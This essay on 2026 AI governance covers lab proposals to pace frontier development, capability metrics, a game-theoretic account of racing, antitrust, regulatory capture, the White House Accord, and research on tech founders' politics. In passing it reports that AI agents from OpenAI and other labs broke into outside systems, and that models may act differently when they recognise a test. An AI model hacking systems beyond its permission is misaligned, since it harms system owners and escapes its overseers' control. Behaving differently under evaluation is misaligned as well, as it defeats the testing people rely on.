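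Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which it had supported, spared small companies. Sacks had exaggerated Anthropic's influence on the states. Many state AI laws concern faked pictures or automated decisions about jobs and loans, which have little to do with frontier models, and Anthropic had declined to support SB 1047 until Senator Scott Wiener softened it. Sacks's accusation about motives was harder to answer, and it came to apply to most of the industry in 2026, when the other leading labs began asking for limits too.

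### What the labs proposed in 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, including Amodei and staff of small venture-backed labs such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

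The signers of the open letter wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask for one immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that no lab could hold back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI said in a statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

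Amodei thought that point had come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

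He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument answers the best objection to delay, that nobody would know what to do with the time, but it is a forecast about research not yet done.

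Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between labs were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

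At the end of November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for a law, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, describes most of the details. The law would have five parts:

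1. **Risk assessments.** Labs would assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would check whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, escape control or otherwise threaten national security. The government could block a release or even a training run, but only through a defined procedure.
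3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the labs and check that safety practices operate as the labs describe them, much as bank examiners do.
4. **A speed limit.** A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would stop labs from passing certain levels of capability until their safety and security measures had caught up. In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that labs spend on making models more capable, but he now preferred thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer.

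Anthropic itself adopted weaker versions of some of these measures. It promised not to use a new frontier model for such research during the first 14 days after training, and it delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But their proposal gave the government no role, set no waiting period and named nobody to enforce the limits. The Canadian education researcher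 Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

### How to measure what to limit

A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is useful because labs already calculate it and people can take the same test. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess English text letter by letter to estimate how predictable it is.

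Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. That can make a model a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

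Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of the year's strongest models may therefore fall below the threshold in SB 53, a law Anthropic supported. This weakens the case for using training compute as the measure, as existing laws do. Vitalik Buterin had warned in 2025 that rules based on the cost of training go out of date quickly.

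Amodei's plan depends on tests of specific dangers, such as hacking, which are closer to the public's concerns. These tests are harder to standardize, and a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently. Neither company has yet offered a measure that a regulator could adopt as is.

### A lab that wants to slow down needs no permission

Sacks gave the simplest objection to these proposals the day after Amodei's September essay. By then he had left his White House post and was chairing the president's council of science advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wrote that they should make that agreement but stop asking for anything in return.

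He objected in particular to the companies' requests that the government suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and create an approval process that would supersede product liability. In his view, lawsuits and market pressure already discipline the companies. He also questioned whether METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named as a possible partner, was independent. In an interview with CBS News for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

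The criticism is partly right. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and Anthropic delayed its next one, and neither needed a law to do so. It is fair to question how seriously a company takes its own warnings if it keeps building.

The case against Sacks is that one lab's restraint may cost it a great deal and achieve little. Suppose labs A and B compete for $100 billion in profit. They split it equally if they move at the same pace, but if only one slows down, it gets $20 billion and its rival gets $80 billion. A catastrophe would wipe out both companies' profits. Its chance is 10% if both slow down, 20% if only one does and 30% if both race. Multiplying each lab's share by the chance that no catastrophe happens gives these expected profits, in billions of dollars:

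| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| **A races** | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

If B slows down, A gets 45 by slowing down and 64 by racing. If B races, A gets 16 by slowing down and 35 by racing. Racing is more profitable either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 35, although each would get 45 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A followed Sacks's advice while B raced, A would lose more than half its expected profit and the risk would fall only from 30% to 20%.

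Racing gains a lab $19 billion whatever the other lab does, so an outside penalty of more than $19 billion would make slowing down the better choice in every case. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The size of the fine needed to deter a frontier lab may be why Amodei wants the government to be able to block a training run.

The numbers in the table are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If a lab that slowed down alone would still keep $45 billion of the market, A would do better by slowing down whatever B did. A would get 45 instead of 44 if B slowed down, and 36 instead of 35 if B raced. Sacks would then be right that the labs need no help. Short delays probably work like this, since few customers change suppliers within two weeks.

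That gives a rough way to tell how much restraint a lab can manage alone. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself and proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would separate today's AI from a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add a year to a year and a half, close to the extra time Amodei said he wanted.

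The table also assumes that the labs choose once, but they release models repeatedly and can watch each other. A lab that broke an agreement would gain $19 billion in that round and lose $10 billion in every later round if its rival then raced too, so it would soon lose more than it had gained. Embedded evaluators would help, because a lab can respond to cheating only if it finds out. But the threat of losing later rounds is weak if a lab expects recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead.

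### Antitrust, China and labs that gain from delay

American antitrust law makes an agreement difficult even when both labs want one, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. When Sacks told the labs to "agree" not to build superintelligence, he may have meant separate promises, which are much safer legally than a joint one.

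His worry about a cartel is also reasonable. Labs spend enormous sums on each new model, so they might welcome a joint slowdown even if AI posed no danger, and their wanting one does not show that the public needs it. A law avoids much of this problem because companies may lawfully ask Congress for a rule and obey it, and legislators rather than competitors set the pace. Amodei's November plan relies mainly on legislation, which weakens the cartel charge but makes the charge of regulatory capture more relevant.

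Competitors abroad can also undo a joint slowdown. Suppose a Chinese lab kept racing and took $30 billion of the $100 billion market if both American labs slowed down, but nothing if they raced. Slowing down would leave each American lab with $35 billion. The risk would be 20% because one lab is still racing, so its expected profit would be $28 billion. Both would then prefer to race and get $35 billion. Amodei proposes restricting China's supply of advanced chips while negotiating with its government, which he says gives American labs enough of a lead to be somewhat cautious. A lead of only a few months would not leave time for many 90-day waits.

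Finally, some labs may gain from delay. A lab that has fallen behind can use a slowdown to catch up, so its support is weak evidence of concern about safety. A lab that is ahead may hope that the rules will preserve its lead. The communications scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf thought the industry should not regulate itself, though he did not conclude that Amodei was insincere.

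### Testing the capture charge

If Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators, its proposals should put most of the burden on weaker competitors and exempt or protect Anthropic. In Stigler's example of regulatory capture, railroads wanted weight limits on the trucks that competed with them, not on their own trains.

The proposals would have fairly little effect on small companies because the rules would apply to firms that train models at the frontier. A startup that builds a legal research tool on Claude would probably have no obligations. The companies most at risk are well-funded newcomers about to reach the frontier. Parekh observed that the power to block training, combined with capability thresholds, comes close to requiring a license to train. A newcomer would have to satisfy an agency before it could compete, while Anthropic already has safety staff, evaluators and experience with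 officials. Capture of this kind would protect three or four large companies from new competitors.

Makers of open-weight models have more reason to worry, because they cannot keep safeguards in place after release. A rule that allowed dangerous models to be released only with safeguards that match the danger would in practice forbid open release above some level of capability. If regulators set that level at the frontier, the rule would not affect most current open-weight models, but later ones would reach it unless regulators raised it.

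Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on free models, because they limit what it can charge. According to Willison, it was notably absent from the signers of a public letter defending open weights in July. It replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". In the same reply, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation spreads dangerous abilities, and it also lets competitors copy Anthropic's work cheaply. Because Anthropic's safety argument and business interest coincide so closely, it is hard to infer its motives from its position.

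Other parts of the November plan would cost Anthropic money or freedom. Two of them concern benefits that industries usually seek from federal law:

- **Liability.** Amodei wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Operators of American nuclear plants, by contrast, accepted strict federal licensing and got a cap on their liability. In September Sacks had accused the labs of wanting an approval process that would supersede product liability, and the November plan explicitly rules that out.
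- **State laws.** Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. An established company that wanted protection would more likely ask for one national rule that no state could exceed, as OpenAI and others had done during the fight over preemption.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and agrees with them. He accepts federal preemption on ordinary matters such as content labels, but thinks states must stay free to act on frontier models.

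The speed limit would probably constrain the leading lab most, because that lab's newest model is the best tool for building the next one. In November the leader was Anthropic, or Anthropic and OpenAI together. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning in a volatile market proves little, but shares would be expected to rise if investors thought the plan would cost Anthropic little or hurt its rivals more.

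Stigler's theory fits OpenAI's proposal less well, since the proposal includes no regulator to capture. The cartel objection is stronger, because the labs would set the limits and judge the safeguards themselves.

Capture can also happen after a well-meant law passes. Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where the precedent is mixed. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review by David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, who found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks they supervised. In 2014 journalists broadcast recordings that a dismissed examiner, Carmen Segarra, had secretly made while supervising Goldman Sachs, in which her colleagues sounded reluctant to challenge the bank. The examiners had not been bribed, but they worked among bankers every day and depended on them for information. AI evaluators would face the same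 pressure, and many would come from a small community in which people often move between labs and safety groups. Sacks's question about METR's independence therefore deserves an answer, such as public funding for evaluators or a rule against taking a job with a lab they have inspected.

In the terms Andreessen borrowed from Yandle, Anthropic is both Baptist and bootlegger, because it has a moral argument for rules and would gain from some of them. The charge that its warnings were a pretext has become harder to sustain since October 2025. Mythos found serious flaws in widely used software, agents from several labs broke into other people's systems, and the government used its new interest in AI to shut down Anthropic's products. Sacks has not changed his view. Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture" too. *National Review*'s summary of Terry (2026),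 *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### The White House Accord

The compromise now in force is much weaker than Amodei's plan. On September 29, 2026, two and a half weeks after his first essay, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

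1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that models do not break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the same things.
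4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. Two years later, all three voluntarily accepted audits in an accord that creates no legal obligation. They also accepted a duty to stop their models from hacking, which was hard to refuse after that summer's incidents. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the approach of working with the companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

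The accord does little about the problem in the payoff table because it sets no pace and no penalty for racing. A lab could audit itself thoroughly and still go as fast as it liked. The accord may help indirectly, since a lab that trusted its rivals' audits would have less reason to suspect them of cutting corners. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is close to the coordination Sacks objected to. A president's signature does not by itself suspend antitrust law, so the companies will have to avoid discussing how fast to release new models, the subject that mattered most to Amodei.

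The signers accepted that Congress might eventually turn these measures into law. The Cato Institute analyst who had called the federal review a disguised licensing system expected the new Congress to want heavy regulation (Londoño 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). He hoped that the need to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation would produce a modest law. An accord that the largest companies have already signed would be an obvious starting point for one.

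On December 3 the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

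## Whether belief or interest better explains the resistance

People on both sides of the AI disputes accuse each other of acting for money. A single case rarely shows whether belief or interest is the motive, because an investor who dislikes regulation on principle usually also profits from weaker rules. Surveys and donation records cover more people, including some whose beliefs and interests conflict, and they suggest that most technology founders distrust regulation for reasons beyond their own companies. But a few very rich donors, whose politics are not typical of founders, supplied most of the money for the campaign against AI laws.

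### What founders think

The best evidence on founders comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2019. In February 2017 they tried to survey 4,245 founders and chief executives from a random sample of Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 (16%) replied, and they analyzed the 603 replies from American citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires. For comparison they surveyed 1,152 political donors, with extra weight on the top 1%, and 1,636 members of the public. They registered their predictions beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the answers.

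The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. Some 83% favored higher taxes on people earning over $1 million, and 82% wanted universal health care even if it raised taxes. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labor unions to lose influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Each person then chose among four combinations of policy:

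| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly, tax the wealthy for social programs | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Don't regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Don't regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

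The figures in the last column are rough because they cover only about 70 people. The difference between founders and donors is much too large to be sampling error, though founders who answer political surveys may differ from those who don't.

Founders were also less libertarian than the general public. When asked whether they would like to live in a society where government provided only defense and police, 23.5% said yes, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans in the public sample. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a 2025 essay in American Affairs by someone who identifies with the industry, uses these figures to argue that Silicon Valley was never really libertarian. It quotes Gregory Ferenstein, who co-authored the survey, calling the local ideology "pro-market, but it is not pro-liberty". On this view, people in tech want fewer rules because they think progress will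 benefit everyone, and they want a government that can build things.

The essay is right that few founders want a minimal state. But techno-libertarianism is a narrower belief about digital technology, and a founder can support public health care while wanting officials to leave software alone. The survey had no question about whether founders think technology spreads power, so it measures only their view of regulation.

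### Self-interest and florists

Broockman and colleagues tested whether founders dislike regulation simply because their own companies stand to lose from it, by asking about other people's businesses. They asked half of the founders and half of the public whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the rest whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most of the public, 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, thought the florists' practice was unfair.

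In a second experiment, people rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that government regulation does more harm than good. The statement referred to business in general for some people and to technology, finance or pharmaceuticals for others. Founders agreed more strongly about technology than about finance, by 0.78 points. This gap is not clear evidence of self-interest, because Democratic donors showed the same gap although most of them had no technology company to protect. Founders' distrust of regulation extended beyond their own industry but was not absolute. They averaged about 2.1 for finance, below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, so they leaned slightly toward thinking that regulating banks is worthwhile.

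These tests rule out only the narrowest kind of self-interest. Anyone who runs a company benefits from the freedom to set prices and dismiss staff, and a founder may defend that freedom for florists because the same principle protects founders. The survey covered drones, self-driving cars and internet data, but not technology that might kill large numbers of people. A founder who opposes "tight" regulation of business could still support safety tests for the most capable AI models.

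### Whether the views come before the money

If owning a company makes people oppose regulation, students who have never owned one should not share the founders' views. In March 2018 the same researchers surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. They compared computer science majors, many of whom would enter the industry, with biology majors.

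Light regulation with taxes on the wealthy was the choice of 57% of the computer science students, close to the founders' 60%, and of 39% of the biology students. The computer science students also agreed with founders that it is fair for florists and Uber to raise prices when demand is high, but on unions they resembled other Democrats. Trust in markets therefore seems to form before people get rich, while hostility to unions may develop when they start employing others.

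Broockman and colleagues admit that students may already be thinking of their future interests, but reply that such students would then oppose taxes on the wealthy, since many of them can expect to be wealthy. This reply is good but incomplete, because regulation can stop a startup before it earns anything, while high taxes matter only to founders who have already succeeded. An ambitious student might therefore reasonably worry more about regulation. Stanford's computer science students may also have absorbed the industry's views from teachers, friends and visiting investors. The survey compared different people at one time, so showing that the views lasted, or what caused them, would require following the same people from university into business.

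Studies of ordinary tech workers show a related but less uniform pattern. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech* describes research by Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling, who called American tech workers "liberal and anti-establishment". *The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) used European surveys from 2012 to 2020 and found that tech workers there also valued individualism and openness to change, but were not a wholly distinct or uniform group.

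### Where the campaign money came from

Founders with these views can try to change the Democratic Party from inside or leave it. Neil Malhotra, a co-author of the survey, described this choice in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "voice" and "exit". The 2018 paper predicted that founders would push Democrats toward lighter regulation, and most Democratic donors in its survey expected founders' influence to grow. Instead, relations between the industry and the party worsened, and in 2024 some of the richest people in tech backed Trump.

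Most of their colleagues did not follow them. Reilly Steel reported in ProMarket on the political donations of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies. About half were conservatives in 2001. By 2022, 35% were conservatives and 45% were liberals, and technology was among the industries that had moved left. The overall shift leveled off but had not reversed by the end of 2024. The average dollar they gave, however, went to the right, and further right than at the start of the century. Anna Massoglia of OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, told CBS News during the 2024 campaign that Big Tech was not switching sides, but that an "anti-establishment conservative faction" was becoming more active.

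Venture capitalists who supported Kamala Harris surveyed their own group in August 2024, and 98% said that a few billionaires could not accurately speak for them, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024). The figure is weak evidence about investors in general, because the group already supported Harris.

Spending on the 2026 elections was even more concentrated. Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, tracked $199 million in political contributions from 18 companies connected with AI. Andreessen Horowitz gave 47% of it, about $94 million, though the firm also invests in cryptocurrency and some of the money may have served those interests. OpenAI gave 25%, about $50 million, and Anthropic gave 10%.

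OpenAI says it does not give to political committees itself, because it wants to keep control of its political spending, Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. The tracker's figure matches what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave personally. Marc Andreessen, whose firm was the largest contributor, cited President Biden's proposed tax on very rich households among his reasons for supporting Trump, yet 83% of the founders in the 2017 survey wanted higher taxes on top earners. A survey of typical founders can therefore explain why the campaign found a sympathetic audience in Silicon Valley, but it is little evidence of the funders' motives.

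### What each explanation predicts

Writers offer four main explanations for the resistance. All four usually predict that a company will oppose a costly rule, but they differ about what happens when beliefs and profits conflict.

| Explanation | What people should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Refuse favors from the state as well as burdens, and defend even their competitors against it |
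| Commercial interest | Accept contracts, subsidies and rules that hurt rivals, and drop any principle that becomes expensive |
| Rivalry with China | Give up Chinese customers, and accept government controls that protect the American lead |
| Hostility to democratic control | Welcome state contracts and friendly officials, but resist legislatures and courts even when their rules are cheap |

Both explanations can be true. FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires* (2025) cites a Washington Post analysis of the 100 richest Americans that attributed the shift of tech money toward Republicans to both libertarian ideals and economic interests. People may also come to believe what suits their interests, in which case the question of which motive came first may have no answer.

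Rivalry with China is weakest as an explanation when it conflicts with profit. In December 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, ending a ban that the government had imposed for national security. van Wijk and Ferreira Gomes (2026), in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace?*, a report for the Dutch institute Clingendael, treat the decision as a sign of the influence of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the same week Trump signed his order against state AI laws, citing the race with foreign adversaries.

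Nvidia's position fits both commercial interest and a sincere belief in free trade, although a libertarian should dislike the government's 25% share. Some people may still sincerely fear China. Dario Amodei wants tighter chip controls, but his position does not test the explanation either, because Anthropic does not sell chips and would face weaker Chinese competitors.

Lobbying records are weak evidence that commercial interest explains the resistance. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists the topics that companies disclosed for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic raised defense procurement and "supply chain risk", the label that the Defense Department had tried to attach to it. OpenAI raised copyright and infrastructure,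 and Meta raised encryption and the movement of data across borders. Each company lobbied on issues that affected it, which is consistent with commercial interest. But a company with sincere principles would also lobby on the laws that affect it, and the topic lists don't show which side each company took.

The parties that companies fund are no better a test of their motives, because a donor who sincerely cared only about AI policy would also support allies in both parties. Futurism accused AI companies of cynically playing both sides because political committees linked to OpenAI had put $8 million into Republican races and $14.1 million into Democratic ones, while committees linked to Anthropic had put in $5.2 million and $11 million respectively.

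Steel found that companies with more liberal leaders were much more likely to speak out for LGBTQ rights, but warned that ideology may do little to change how companies lobby on economic matters. He cites the law firm Paul Weiss, which had a left-leaning reputation, as an example of belief giving way. After Trump's executive order threatened its business in 2025, the firm quickly settled, promising free legal work for causes the administration supported and dropping its diversity policies.

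Some people also appear to have held to principle when it did not serve their interests. Analysts at the Cato Institute criticized the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, although Anthropic had supported the kind of AI laws they opposed. Andreessen mocked the controls too, while Anthropic was funding his political opponents. He may have feared that the government would treat his own companies the same way, but a purely selfish investor might have kept quiet about a rival's trouble. Other cases are harder to interpret. Elon Musk backed SB 1047, which could have covered his own company, and then reportedly helped to stop a much milder federal order in May 2026. Investors who had praised decentralized decision-making asked Congress to override the states.

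### Disagreement inside OpenAI

The most useful test compares people who work for the same company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reviewed federal records from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that the Brockmans had given a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and the pro-Trump MAGA Inc. OpenAI employees gave to the other side. Sixteen donated $86,000 to Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat, and seventeen gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress. Others gave $405,000 to committees supporting Bores.

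Employees who own shares in OpenAI would lose money if regulation made the company less valuable, so company interest alone cannot explain these gifts in support of regulation. Five Anthropic employees gave $2.2 million to Public First, more than twice what Amodei gave. Their motives are harder to separate, because their convictions, Anthropic's official position and its commercial advantage were all reasons to give.

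The OpenAI donors are a small and unusual group, however. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which examined direct gifts to candidates up to the end of March 2026, found that many of OpenAI's largest donors appeared to work on safety. It also suggested that effective altruism might partly explain the giving at both labs. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such people have talent that is hard to replace. Unlike most employees, they can oppose their own president without much fear for their jobs. Their combined gifts of about $584,000 were also little more than 1% of what the Brockmans gave. Belief clearly influenced who gave to whom, but the size of the gifts depended on the donors' wealth.

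### Whether the real target is democracy

Some critics think the ideology's effects matter more than whether its followers are motivated by belief or profit. David Golumbia argued in *Cyberlibertarianism*, published posthumously in 2024, that its main effect is to take away democratic governments' power to decide which technologies a society should have. He wanted governments to regain that power through regulation, licensing or even outright bans. In his account, many followers, including people on the left, do not realize that their ideas about openness and decentralization serve right-wing interests.

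A severe review in Logos, *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, criticizes him for never defining democracy and for putting people with opposite aims under one label. His cyberlibertarians include Google, Facebook and Peter Thiel, but also Wikipedia, the American Civil Liberties Union and Yochai Benkler, whose work on how power became concentrated online is among the best evidence against techno-libertarianism. Golumbia also called the ideology "inchoate", meaning that its leading believers often hide their politics. The reviewer objects that this let him ignore what they wrote. The claim also makes his theory very hard to test, because a denial can count as more concealment.

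Golumbia's claim about antidemocratic effects does not depend on anyone's motives, so some of this criticism does not apply to it. It fits the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have stopped elected legislatures from making decisions about technology. But it fits other cases badly, such as the fight over the Clipper chip, where the programmers who opposed the chip were on the same side as most Americans.

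Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, argue more narrowly that a network around Thiel opposes "not government as such but democratic accountability over it". They trace the network's outlook to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, which predicted that technology would let the rich move their wealth beyond the reach of democratic taxation. Thiel has called it the most influential book he has read and wrote the preface to its 2020 edition. His 2009 statement that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible" also supports this reading.

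The argument explains why a man who praises cryptocurrency as libertarian would help to found Palantir, whose contract with Britain's health service was initially worth £330 million, but commercial interest explains it equally well. A company that wants government money and few rules will look the same whether its owner dislikes democracy or merely likes profit. Telling these motives apart would require cases where an owner gave up money to avoid democratic oversight, and Gane and Burrows do not offer any. They say they trace affinities between ideas and outcomes without claiming that the ideas caused the outcomes. Two investors can use the same words because they read the same book, or because the words help them argue for what each already wanted.

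The theory also fits some people much better than others. Most founders in the 2017 survey wanted the government to tax them more, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to escape democratic obligations. Van Wijk and Ferreira Gomes write that techno-libertarians understand liberty as freedom from regulation and democratic constraint, and they warn that not all technology entrepreneurs think alike. Yet they count Sam Altman as a techno-libertarian, although he had asked the Senate to consider licensing powerful models. It is not clear what he would have to say or do to fall outside their definition.

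The people whose motives matter most are the hardest to study. *A class for itself?*, a study of the 100 richest people in technology, reports that its researchers approached everyone on the list and got one face-to-face interview. They analyzed tweets instead, which show what those people wanted the public to read. In the eight disputes, the plainest admission of a private motive came from Sam Bankman-Fried, and he made it only when supporting regulation no longer helped him.
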